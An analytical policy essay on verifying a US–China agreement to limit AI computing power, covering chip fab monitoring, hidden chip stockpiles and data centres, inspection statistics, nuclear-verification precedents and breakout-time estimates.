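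Progress on lithography has been slower. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, has confirmed that China is working on EUV (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts its output at only 15 watts, compared with hundreds of watts in ASML's commercial machines. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. But a light source is only one component, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process before 2030.

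China's homemade DUV machines are closer to practical use. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that production has begun. According to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026), the target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. That is far too few for China's chip industry but could be plenty for a small secret fab. A modern ASML DUV machine can expose more than 200 wafers an hour. If each wafer needed 100 exposures, one machine could process 1,000 wafers in about 500 hours, or three weeks. Chinese machines would probably be slower and less accurate, but a few might be enough.

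### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The best-documented stockpile of parts came from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. The United States barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, but a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo ordered dies as if they were its own products and passed them to Huawei. In October 2024 researchers found one of these dies inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. By then TSMC had made nearly three million of them, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China. CSIS estimated two million, according to Shilov.

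Huawei also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for these dies. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Earlier shipments and other suppliers brought China's total to 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

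If Huawei had put 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, with two dies in each and a 75% packaging yield, it would have had about 1.1 million chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rates the 910C at 60% of an H100, so these chips would have equaled about 650,000 H100e, close to the median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies and a standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so 2.9 million good dies would fill roughly 1,500 carriers, which would fit in a small warehouse.

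Huawei used much of this stock in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that the rest will be gone by the end of 2026. But Epoch calculates what remains by subtracting estimated use from estimated purchases, so it could easily miss a small reserve. If 5% of the 13 million stacks were still in storage, they would be enough for about 60,000 more 910Cs, or 37,000 H100e. The baseline inventory should therefore cover uncut wafers, loose dies and HBM stacks as well as finished chips.

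Sophgo's orders also show that a fab can make undeclared chips without knowing it. TSMC knew how many dies it had made, but not who would use them. The US government tightened its rules for contract chipmakers in January 2025, but the committee says Chinese designers can still get around them by keeping a chip below 30 billion transistors and leaving out HBM. An agreement could close this gap by having inspectors approve the design of every large die before a fab makes it.

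### The case that inspectors could prevent it

Advanced chips come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU*, an Existential Risk Observatory study, that fabs for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to hold for the coming years. If inspectors could not track a fab's output, the parties could halt its production. MIRI makes a similar argument, noting that perhaps two or three plants support the TSMC process that most AI chips use.

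Monitoring could begin with chipmaking equipment. Aarne and Petrie propose registering fabs and some types of equipment, with inspectors making random visits to check that each machine is still on its registered production line. A missing lithography machine would be an early warning of a secret fab, perhaps years before it produced a chip. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds surveillance for new fab construction and controls on materials such as silicon wafers.

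Inside a declared fab, inspectors would compare the number of wafers that entered with what came out:

dies printed = good dies shipped + dies in storage + defective dies destroyed

MIRI suggests using cameras and spot checks to count components at each stage, and checking that the fab properly disposes of defective parts. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. They also suggest locking the equipment in fabs that make the security processors in their proposal, so that it could print a different design only with an inspector's authorisation. The same lock on AI chip lines would make it harder to print AI dies on wafers declared as phone chips.

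Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring EUV machines and the production of HBM and logic dies, along with packaging, testing and server assembly. Monitoring several stages would help because a cheat would have to falsify all the records consistently. If a fab underreported its good dies, the packaging plant would also have to hide the extra packages, and the memory maker would have to hide the stacks inside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think interviews and whistleblower protections could also help verify claims about chip production.

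Scher and colleagues propose banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. Inspectors would then only have to establish whether a fab was making any AI chips, instead of whether it had made exactly as many as it reported. But they would still need access to fabs that made other chips, and the world would have to go without new AI chips.

### The case that they could not

Much of the argument about bottlenecks depends on EUV machines, which China's current AI chips do not need. SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips with DUV machines, and China already has many of them. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. China spent $38 billion on products and services from foreign chip equipment companies in 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, China can still buy an older ASML model that can make 7 nm chips.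 Chinese fabs have also used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older machines.

Makers' records show where they delivered a machine, but not necessarily where it is now. US officials need Chinese permission to check on equipment in China. Visits can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the officials. Some buyers have apparently misled their suppliers. According to Wccftech, CSIS's sources said that two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought equipment after promising to use it only for older types of chip, and that SMIC then got it. An agreement could give inspectors much better access, but, as with the census of chips, they would first have to find thousands of machines that have already been sold.

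Chipmaking equipment built in China would have no foreign sales record. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. Its goal, he said, was to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. If the network comes close, inspectors will have to count machines at Chinese toolmakers as well as at ASML.

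Under-reporting yields may be the easiest way to cheat. Suppose that SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend 950 dies and declared a yield of 30% when the true figure was 35%. SMIC would have 140,000 undeclared good dies a month. With enough memory, they would make about 315,000 H100e a year, almost three times the output of the small secret fab. A gap of five percentage points would not look suspicious, because yields vary from batch to batch and improve as engineers gain experience.

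Inspectors could deal with this by testing samples of the rejected dies and watching the fab destroy the rest. The fab would have to destroy even the dies that really were defective, because some would still be usable. Chip designers build in spare circuits so that they can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest as a slower chip. CSIS's 20% yield figure for SMIC included only fully functional chips, so the other 80% probably included many good enough for a hidden data centre.

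Memory would be a useful check on false yields, since those 315,000 H100e would need more than three million HBM stacks a year. But HBM starts out as ordinary memory, and only about 9% of CXMT's wafers go into it in 2026, so counting the company's wafers would not be enough. Inspectors would need to watch the etching of the vertical connections and the stacking of the dies, the steps that distinguish HBM from other memory. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese packaging companies are also building capacity for these steps, so the work may be spread over many sites.

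The two cases concern different kinds of chips, so they conflict less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that nobody could secretly build a fab for frontier chips this decade. A small DUV fab that made chips half as fast as an H100 would be much easier, at least for a country that already runs such fabs, and they agree that controls on fabs weaken as the amount of computing power that matters falls. But if the Chinese government wanted undeclared chips, it would probably find it easier to take them from SMIC than to build a second SMIC in secret. Inspectors should therefore give priority to known fabs, packaging plants and memory makers, where they could have people within months if both governments agreed.

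Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up its chip industry under it, and then withdraw. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still have no way to stop this, unless the agreement also limited the number of fabs.

### American and allied fabs

China would have at least as much reason to worry about secret production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. As with the census, a small error in the American count could hide a lot of chips. 1% of Nvidia's output would be 230,000 H100e, or about a quarter of everything Huawei will make.

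The small-fab calculation is also more worrying for China. Nvidia's chips average 3.9 H100e each. Its recent models use two large dies per chip, and a wafer holds about 65 of these dies. If 60% of the dies were good, which is a guess because TSMC keeps its yields secret, 1,000 undeclared wafers a month would make about 900,000 H100e a year before packaging losses. The secret Ascend fab would make 110,000 H100e from the same number of wafers. Huawei is also short of HBM, whereas Nvidia buys about half of the world's supply, so Nvidia's suppliers could hide a diversion of the same size in a much larger flow.

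The United States would also find it hard to build a wholly secret fab. It would need machines from ASML and engineers from a small industry in which many people know each other. It would again be more likely to make undeclared chips at a known fab, perhaps under cover of a classified military contract. China would want to inspect the production lines used for such contracts, and the Pentagon would probably refuse. The two sides might settle for letting inspectors count the wafers and large dies that leave the building, but not examine the circuits on them.

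Most of the relevant factories are in neither country. TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and ASML is Dutch. A US–China agreement would not give Chinese inspectors access to these factories, just as it would not give them access to data centres in Malaysia. South Korea and the Netherlands might accept an international inspectorate if the US pressed them. Taiwan would be much harder to persuade, because China claims the island as its territory and the Taiwanese government would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories. Inspectors from a third country could count the dies instead, but China would then have to trust their counts at the world's largest source of AI chips.

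## Finding hidden chips and data centres

Inspectors in known fabs could slow the growth of a hidden stock, but finding chips that had already left the factory would take a search. It would make sense to begin with sales records, which are easy to check, and then to visit declared sites, look for unexplained power use and construction, and follow the people and suppliers involved. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes unilateral methods, which one government can use alone, from bilateral ones. Satellites and spies are unilateral methods, so either government could start searching before the two had signed anything.

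### Why MIRI's researchers would track chips

Researchers at MIRI considered searching for secret data centres but prefer to track chips through the supply chain. A secret data centre may be hard to detect, and better distributed training will let many data centres work as one, so a forbidden project might not need a conspicuous building. Chips are also closer to what the agreement would regulate. Inspectors may not be able to tell from the outside whether a building holds thousands of accelerators or only ordinary processors used to store videos.

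Another advantage of searching for chips is that a few companies make nearly all of them and can list their serial numbers, whereas nobody has a list of every building that could hold a server. But makers' records often cover only a chip's first few buyers, so inspectors would still need to look for buildings when the records ran out.

### Sales records and declared sites

The baseline inventory would show how many chips were missing. With complete serial numbers, inspectors could notice even a single missing chip, but if they had only totals, errors could hide hundreds of thousands. Inspectors would also need to know who had the missing chips last. If 40,000 chips were missing and 30,000 of them had passed through the same two distributors, inspectors would know whose accounts to read first.

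Records stay useful only if owners report resales. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. It recommends a US–China deal called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip buyers would have to register with the government, accept inspections and get permission to resell under this plan. ChinaTalk recommends that cloud companies identify their customers too, because the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses rented chips.

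At declared sites, inspectors would check that the listed chips were present and that nobody had altered them. They could not test every chip, so they would take a random sample. If they test any given device with probability p, they miss it with probability 1 − p. If a cheat has altered n devices, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one is

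1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors test 1 device in 1,000 and a saboteur has altered 1,000 devices. The formula gives

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%.

The sample would include one altered device on average, but 37% of the time it would include none, so the chance of detection would be 63%. Testing 3 in 1,000 devices would raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume that the owner cannot predict the sample and that the test always recognises an altered device. If the test worked only half the time, the 63% would fall to 39%.

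The formula does not help with undeclared chips. Inspectors draw their sample from the declaration, so a chip missing from it has a p of zero. The chance of detection is zero whether the owner has hidden ten chips or a million. Inspectors could visit every declared site for years, find nothing wrong, and still know very little about whether the declaration was complete.

Inspectors could instead visit sites at random. Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial sites with a large electricity supply, 20 of which secretly contain AI chips. If inspectors visited 100 sites each year and always recognised AI chips, each hidden site would have a 2% chance of being visited. The chance of finding at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 33%. If there were only one hidden site, the chance would be 2%. Few governments would open 100 factories and military bases a year for such a low chance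 of finding a hidden site, so inspectors would need a way to narrow the list.

### Power, cooling and construction

A working data centre has to draw power and get rid of heat. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. The table applies this figure to sites of different sizes.

| H100s at the site | Power | US homes with the same average use | What an outside observer might notice |
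|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 120 | Very little, because many small businesses use as much |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | More power than an ordinary warehouse needs, but normal for a factory |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | A high-voltage connection and large cooling units |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 120,000 | A substation and new power lines, or a dedicated power plant |

These figures fit the guess by Scher and colleagues that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100e but might miss one with 1,000. Newer chips make sites harder to find, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use roughly 40% less electricity for the same computing power.

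Searchers would have to compare individual sites, because the smuggled chips would use too little power to stand out in national electricity statistics. Running all of the roughly 660,000 smuggled H100e would take about 0.9 gigawatts, less than 0.1% of China's average use of more than 1,100 gigawatts. Searchers could use grid operators' records if they could get them and satellite images if they couldn't. Images taken during construction are especially useful, because substations and cooling equipment are easier to see before a roof or a fence goes up.

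Epoch AI already maps large data centres from satellite images. It cautions that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of AI computing power. A 100-megawatt site has room for about 70,000 H100s, so ten could hold all the smuggled chips. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using the computers inside.

A government could also choose a place that already has a good reason to use power. In *AI 2040*, the covert Chinese project is beneath a hydroelectric dam. Chips in storage use no power, so only records or informants could lead inspectors to them.

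Remote methods can still help inspectors choose which sites to visit. Suppose analysts studied the 5,000 industrial sites and flagged 90% of the hidden data centres, along with 5% of the innocent sites. If there were 20 hidden data centres, they would flag 18 of them and 249 innocent sites. Only about one flagged site in 15 would be a hidden data centre, so a flag would be far too weak to support an accusation. But if inspectors made their 100 visits among the flagged sites, they would almost certainly find at least one hidden data centre. If there were only one to find, their chance of finding it would rise from 2% with randomly chosen visits to 36%.

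Inspectors would have to arrive quickly. Ten thousand H100s fit in 1,250 servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes, so a few trucks could remove them within days. The substation and cooling units would remain, and the owner could say they were for something else.

### People and suppliers

Someone has to sell and install every chip in a hidden data centre. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), the C4ADS report on restricted Nvidia chips, traces three routes into China: direct purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a large importer already under US scrutiny. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the Chinese military's procurement documents to study what AI equipment it wants. BIS, the US agency that enforces export controls, has issued guidance to help companies recognise diversion schemes.

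This kind of search depends more on whether a purchase was recorded than on how large it was. The C4ADS records revealed purchases of a few dozen chips, but a shipment of 100,000 could go unnoticed in the same sources if the documents did not name the product. These records are also more useful for finding smugglers and careless institutions than for finding a government project, which could keep its contracts secret. A government would still need network switches, cooling equipment and transformers, so inspectors could ask the suppliers of those goods about unusual orders.

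Large projects are harder to keep secret because more people know about them. If each person has a 0.5% chance each year of telling the other side, the chance that at least one of 50 people does so within a year is 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or 22%. With 500 people it is 92%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that people act independently, which they would not. For example, a government that watched its staff closely and threatened their families could make everyone less likely to talk.

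An agreement could make it safer for people to report hidden chips and data centres. Both governments could exempt reports to the inspectors from their secrecy laws, and other countries could offer asylum to informants and their families. If inspectors went straight to a site after a tip, the government could work out who knew about it, so they would have to make the source less obvious, for example by mixing these visits with random ones. They would also have to check tips against other evidence, since a government could plant a false one to get inspectors into its rival's military base.

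None of these methods is reliable alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining several, so that some make up for the weaknesses of others. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that a covert attacker loses if it is exposed even once, whereas an open attacker can keep trying, so combining methods suits the search for a secret cheat. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%. Real methods would not be fully independent, though, because hiding a project inside a closed military zone would make it harder to photograph, visit and infiltrate.

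### Checking South Africa's declaration

Nuclear inspectors have had to check whether a country had declared all its nuclear material. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. A few months later it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material, including the uranium from the bombs, but did not say what that uranium had been for. The inspectors could measure the material on the list, but they also had to find out whether South Africa had left any off.

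Inspectors checked South Africa's declaration of highly enriched uranium by reconstructing past production. The uranium came from one pilot plant, which separated natural uranium into a product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a leftover with little of it. Any uranium-235 that went in had to come out in either the product or the leftover. The inspectors used the plant's old operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, then compared the result with the declaration. At first the figures did not seem to balance, and the inspectors resolved the discrepancy only after a long investigation.

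In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The government then let inspectors visit the former weapons sites and question people who had worked there. That September the IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It worded this conclusion carefully because no inspector can prove that nothing is hidden anywhere. The conclusion also depended on unusual cooperation from South Africa, which had given up its bombs before the inspectors came and wanted the world to believe that it had.

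Chips are easier to account for than uranium in some ways. They have serial numbers, whereas inspectors have to weigh and sample uranium, with some error each time. A small shortfall also matters less. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, while a few hundred missing accelerators would change little. Chips also lose value as newer ones appear, whereas highly enriched uranium will still be usable in a thousand years.

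But uranium leaves better evidence than AI chips do. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium years after the work stopped. AI chips leave no such residue. Inspectors in South Africa also needed the records of only one enrichment plant, in the country that had made the declaration. To reconstruct China's supply of chips, inspectors would need records from factories in Taiwan, South Korea and China, and from traders in several other countries, some of whom had broken the law.

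### How much China could hide

In its supplement on covert projects, the AI Futures Project assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before a deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true share is outside it.

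*AI 2040* assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, the year of the deal, so the interval is about 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In July 2026 the median was 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the stock, before accounting for detection. In the story itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e.

Shorter accounts of the plan make the search sound more certain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in monitored sites. But in the original estimate, the 1.4% that China could hide is the top of an 80% interval, so there may be something like a 10% chance that it could hide more. The 1.4% is also a share of the world's computing power, not of China's. If China had 10% of the world's stock, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding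 14% of its own.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the search should be fairly easy because most chips are in giant data centres and customer records would lead inspectors to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, put about 99% of the relevant computing power in large data centres that owners could declare. Even if that is right, the remaining 1% of 200 million H100e is 2 million, more than the median estimate for the covert project. Nvidia's trouble accounting for Megaspeed's chips also suggests that customer records might not lead inspectors to the rest so easily.

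Smuggled chips were already about 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, a larger share than the AI Futures Project estimates. Most of the difference comes from growth in the stock, since the same chips would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million, well inside the estimate's interval. The estimate also counts only chips that a government could obtain for a secret project without leaving clear proof, while the 3% includes every chip smuggled into China. Many of the smuggled chips are probably in commercial data centres that inspectors could find.

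But if smugglers kept taking 3% of the stock as it grew, they would have 6 million H100e when the stock reached 200 million, more than twice the top of the interval. The estimate therefore depends on the United States either reducing smuggling or tracing most of the smuggled chips before a deal. A government that began more than a year before a deal could presumably also hide more.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, writes that the forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis, and asks for more ideas on how to prevent, deter or detect such projects. The scenario may be too pessimistic about what happens after the deal, because its covert project survives only if the United States has no luck finding it once the chips are in place. The team thinks somebody would very probably find a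 project of 500,000 H100e, but is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. The team expects lie detectors and better verification technology to settle the question by 2040.

The estimate covers only Chinese cheating. If the United States kept its 72% share of a stock of 200 million H100e, hiding 0.5% of its chips would give it 720,000 H100e. American newspapers, building permits and local campaigns against data centres would give Chinese searchers some help, but much less if the site were classified.

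### Ambiguous evidence

A search would more often produce indirect evidence, such as an unexplained substation, than a photograph of hidden chips. How much such a clue should count depends partly on what the observer already believed. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a hidden data centre, or odds of 1 to 9. An anomaly that is five times as likely if the data centre exists as if it doesn't would raise the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 36%. Three independent anomalies of that strength would together raise them to 125 to 9, or 93%.

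If the president began with a 1% estimate of the chance of a violation, the same three anomalies would raise it only to 56%. Both people would have reasoned correctly, but one would be nearly certain of a violation while the other would think it only slightly more likely than not. Anomalies may also share an innocent cause, such as a new factory that explains the substation, the cooling units and the guards. The three together would then be little more evidence of a violation than one alone.

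Leaders may also have reasons to prefer an innocent explanation for signs of cheating. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, the typical signal of a nuclear explosion. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. In February 1980 President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. A few months later a White House panel concluded that the signal was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many government scientists disagreed, and no country has admitted to a test. If Carter had accepted that Israel was responsible, he would have had to confront an ally or be seen to do nothing.

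A president who had negotiated an agreement on chips would be under similar pressure. In several of the failures that the AI Futures Project imagines for its own plan, the monitoring works and officials get the evidence, but they defer to companies or underestimate the risk because they want the project to succeed. More sensors would not fix this, but it might help to list in the agreement the anomalies that entitle inspectors to a visit, so that no leader would have to make an accusation to get one. Refusing a visit could count as a violation.

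Even if the United States were sure that China was cheating, it might be unable to convince its allies because its best evidence could be secret. Publishing evidence from a spy or an intercepted message could get the spy killed or end the flow of information.

Even when hidden chips are found, it may be unclear who is responsible. Grunewald recounts that the Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers, and that the Justice Department later took over the case. The smuggling allegations remain unproven. A government caught with a hidden data centre could blame a company like Megaspeed, and it might be telling the truth. Negotiators could avoid the argument about intent by making each government answerable for any undeclared chips on its territory. Governments would then have a reason to search for hidden chips themselves, but they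 would also be liable for smugglers they could not control.

Chips spread across many small sites would be the hardest to find. If a government divided 660,000 H100e into 660 sites of 1,000, each would use about as much power as a small factory, and satellites would probably miss most of them. Having so many sites would, however, make it more likely that at least one was exposed. If each had a 1% chance of exposure in a year, that likelihood would be 1 − 0.99<sup>660</sup>, or 99.9%. But one site would contain only 0.15% of the hidden chips, and the government could dismiss it as the work of a local company. Inspectors would have to use the site's serial numbers, supplier invoices and staff to find the other sites before the government moved the chips.

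## What a hidden stock of chips could do

Finding hidden chips does little good if their owner has already used them to build something dangerous, so negotiators need to know how long that would take with a given stock of chips. The time needed for one training run is easy to calculate, but the run is only part of the work, and nobody knows how large it would have to be to produce a dangerous model.

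### From chips to training time

The time a stock of chips needs for a training run is

training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of theoretical speed that chips reach in practice, here 40%. The largest known runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If all of the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips worked on a run of that size, it would take

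5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (660,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 1.9 million seconds,

or about 22 days. On 10,000 H100e it would take four years.

Runs have grown since then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Leading developers rarely publish the size of their runs, so any figure for late 2026 is a guess. In the early 2020s, the largest runs became four to five times larger each year. After one more year at that pace, they would reach about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The table also includes a run five times larger, in case growth was faster.

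| Training run | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the ban in MIRI's draft treaty) | 3 days | 7 hours | 1 hour |
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B) | 2 weeks | 35 hours | 5 hours |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (largest known runs of 2025) | 4 years | 5 months | 22 days |
| 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP (rough guess for late 2026) | 16 years | 19 months | 3 months |
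| 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 14 months |

A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, because an H100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Even so, 10,000 chips could not produce a frontier model of late 2026 within their useful life. But they could exceed the draft treaty's limit in three days and train a model the size of gpt-oss-120B in two weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

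Without limits on training, a four-year run would be pointless. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 256 times larger when it finished than when it began. But if an agreement held lawful runs at a fixed size, a country that cheated would have time to catch up, even with a slow run.

### What the formula leaves out

Developers run many experiments, some of which fail, before they commit to a large training run. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Senate testimony in which Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, cited estimates that leading laboratories spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. If a hidden project's experiments used four times as much computing power as its final run, the three months in the table would become 15 months.

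Reinforcement learning adds more work. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores the results. The chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which usually uses them less efficiently than ordinary training. At 20% utilisation, all the times in the table double. The project would also need thousands of tasks with reliable scoring programs. It could store a copy of the public internet before the agreement took effect, but it would probably have to build or steal the tasks.

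After training a model, the owner has to run it. If each copy running continuously occupies one H100e, a stock of 10,000 H100e could run 10,000 copies, enough for a large hacking campaign or a research programme. The owner might not have to train the model, because a stolen copy of one with a trillion parameters fits on a cheap portable drive. The owner could start running a stolen model within days, even on a stock that would need 16 years to train a frontier model.

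The formula also assumes that all the chips can work together. If the owner split 660,000 H100e among 660 sites of 1,000 each, one site alone would need about 40 years for the run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The sites could train together by exchanging compressed updates like those used for Covenant-72B. For a trillion-parameter model, each site would send a 27-gigabyte update after every five minutes of work, which would take 22 seconds on a 10-gigabit-per-second line. But Covenant-72B used only about 20 groups of chips, and each site here would need the combined updates of 659 others. Searchers could also look for regular bursts of traffic among hundreds of supposed warehouses.

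A hidden project might also need hundreds of researchers and engineers. The formula omits all this, so it gives only a minimum time for a project that starts from nothing. It is a poor guide to what the same chips could do with a stolen model.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

Negotiators of the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme used a similar calculation. The United States wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Leaving aside any uranium that Iran had already partly enriched, the calculation was

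breakout time = enrichment work for one bomb ÷ (centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year).

Turning natural uranium into a bomb's worth of weapons-grade material takes about 5,000 standard units of enrichment work. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each did a little under one unit a year, and the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, so the job would have taken slightly more than a year. Starting with partly enriched uranium would have been faster, so the deal also capped Iran's stock of it at 300 kilograms.

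The year was meant to give inspectors time to notice a breach and other governments time to respond. It did not include the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, and it applied only to known sites. Inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium supply and centrifuge production to guard against secret sites.

The same method gives a limit on chips. For a run of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to take at least a year, a party could have no more than

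2 × 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (31.5 million seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 160,000 H100e.

That is about a quarter of the median estimate for smuggled chips. The declared stocks are much larger. The roughly 14 million H100e in the United States at the end of 2025 could finish the run in four days if they could all work on it together, and China's 2 million could do it in a month. In practice they could not work together so smoothly, because they belong to many companies and sit in many buildings, but a government that left the agreement could pool them. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that an American national project could bring the growth in training compute forward by two years.

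An agreement could therefore guarantee a year's warning of overt breakout only if most declared chips stopped working soon after a party left. Joint keys could do this for new chips, but old chips would have to be destroyed or recalled.

Completing a training run of a given size is also a much weaker milestone than acquiring enough uranium for a bomb. The amount of uranium needed depends on physics and weapon design and changes little from year to year. But nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, which is why Scher and colleagues set their limit low. Better algorithms also reduce the FLOP needed for any given ability.

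Weapons-grade uranium has few peaceful uses, so finding an undeclared stock is strong evidence of a weapons project. A large training run is more ambiguous, because it could produce a medical adviser, a tool for hackers, or a model that does both jobs. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it as often as they like, which is impossible with uranium. To define a breakout time for AI, negotiators would have to choose a milestone, such as a training run of a certain size, a model that can help design a pathogen, or AI that can do AI research without people. Each milestone would give a different breakout time and need regular revision.

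A long breakout time does not keep a party in an agreement. Astral Codex Ten observes that the Iran deal barely lasted two years. The United States withdrew in 2018, Iran then expanded its enrichment, and by 2023 a senior US official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days.

### The forecast of more than a decade

The AI Futures Project uses a more ambitious milestone called a decisive strategic advantage, which means AI powerful enough for its owner to overpower every rival. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project calculated that a government hiding 1.5% of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach that point.

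One reader of *AI 2040* worked out that its hidden Chinese project, with about 500,000 H100e, would match the best human experts in every field around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. The reader asked why the project would take more than ten years to do what companies in an open race would do in about one. A member of the *AI 2040* team replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that about half of the scenario's 200 million declared H100e would be used for AI research.

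The team's own rule of thumb allows a rough check. The rule concerns an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), the team estimates that ten times as much computing power makes such an explosion about five times faster. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a team member put a hidden project's computing power at about 30 times less than the leading laboratories had before the deal. Since 5 is about 10<sup>0.7</sup>, the project would be slower by a factor of

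30<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 11.

One year's work would take 11 years, which fits the forecast.

The table applies the rule to other hidden stocks. It assumes that a leading company had 15 million H100e, 30 times the scenario's hidden stock, and would have needed one year. The last column gives the results if ten times the computing power brings only a threefold gain in speed.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Time if 10× compute gives 5× speed | Time if 10× compute gives 3× speed |
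|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (bottom of the team's 80% interval) | 20 years | 8 years |
| 500,000 (the scenario) | 11 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million (the team's median in July 2026) | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2.8 million (top of the interval) | 3 years | 2 years |

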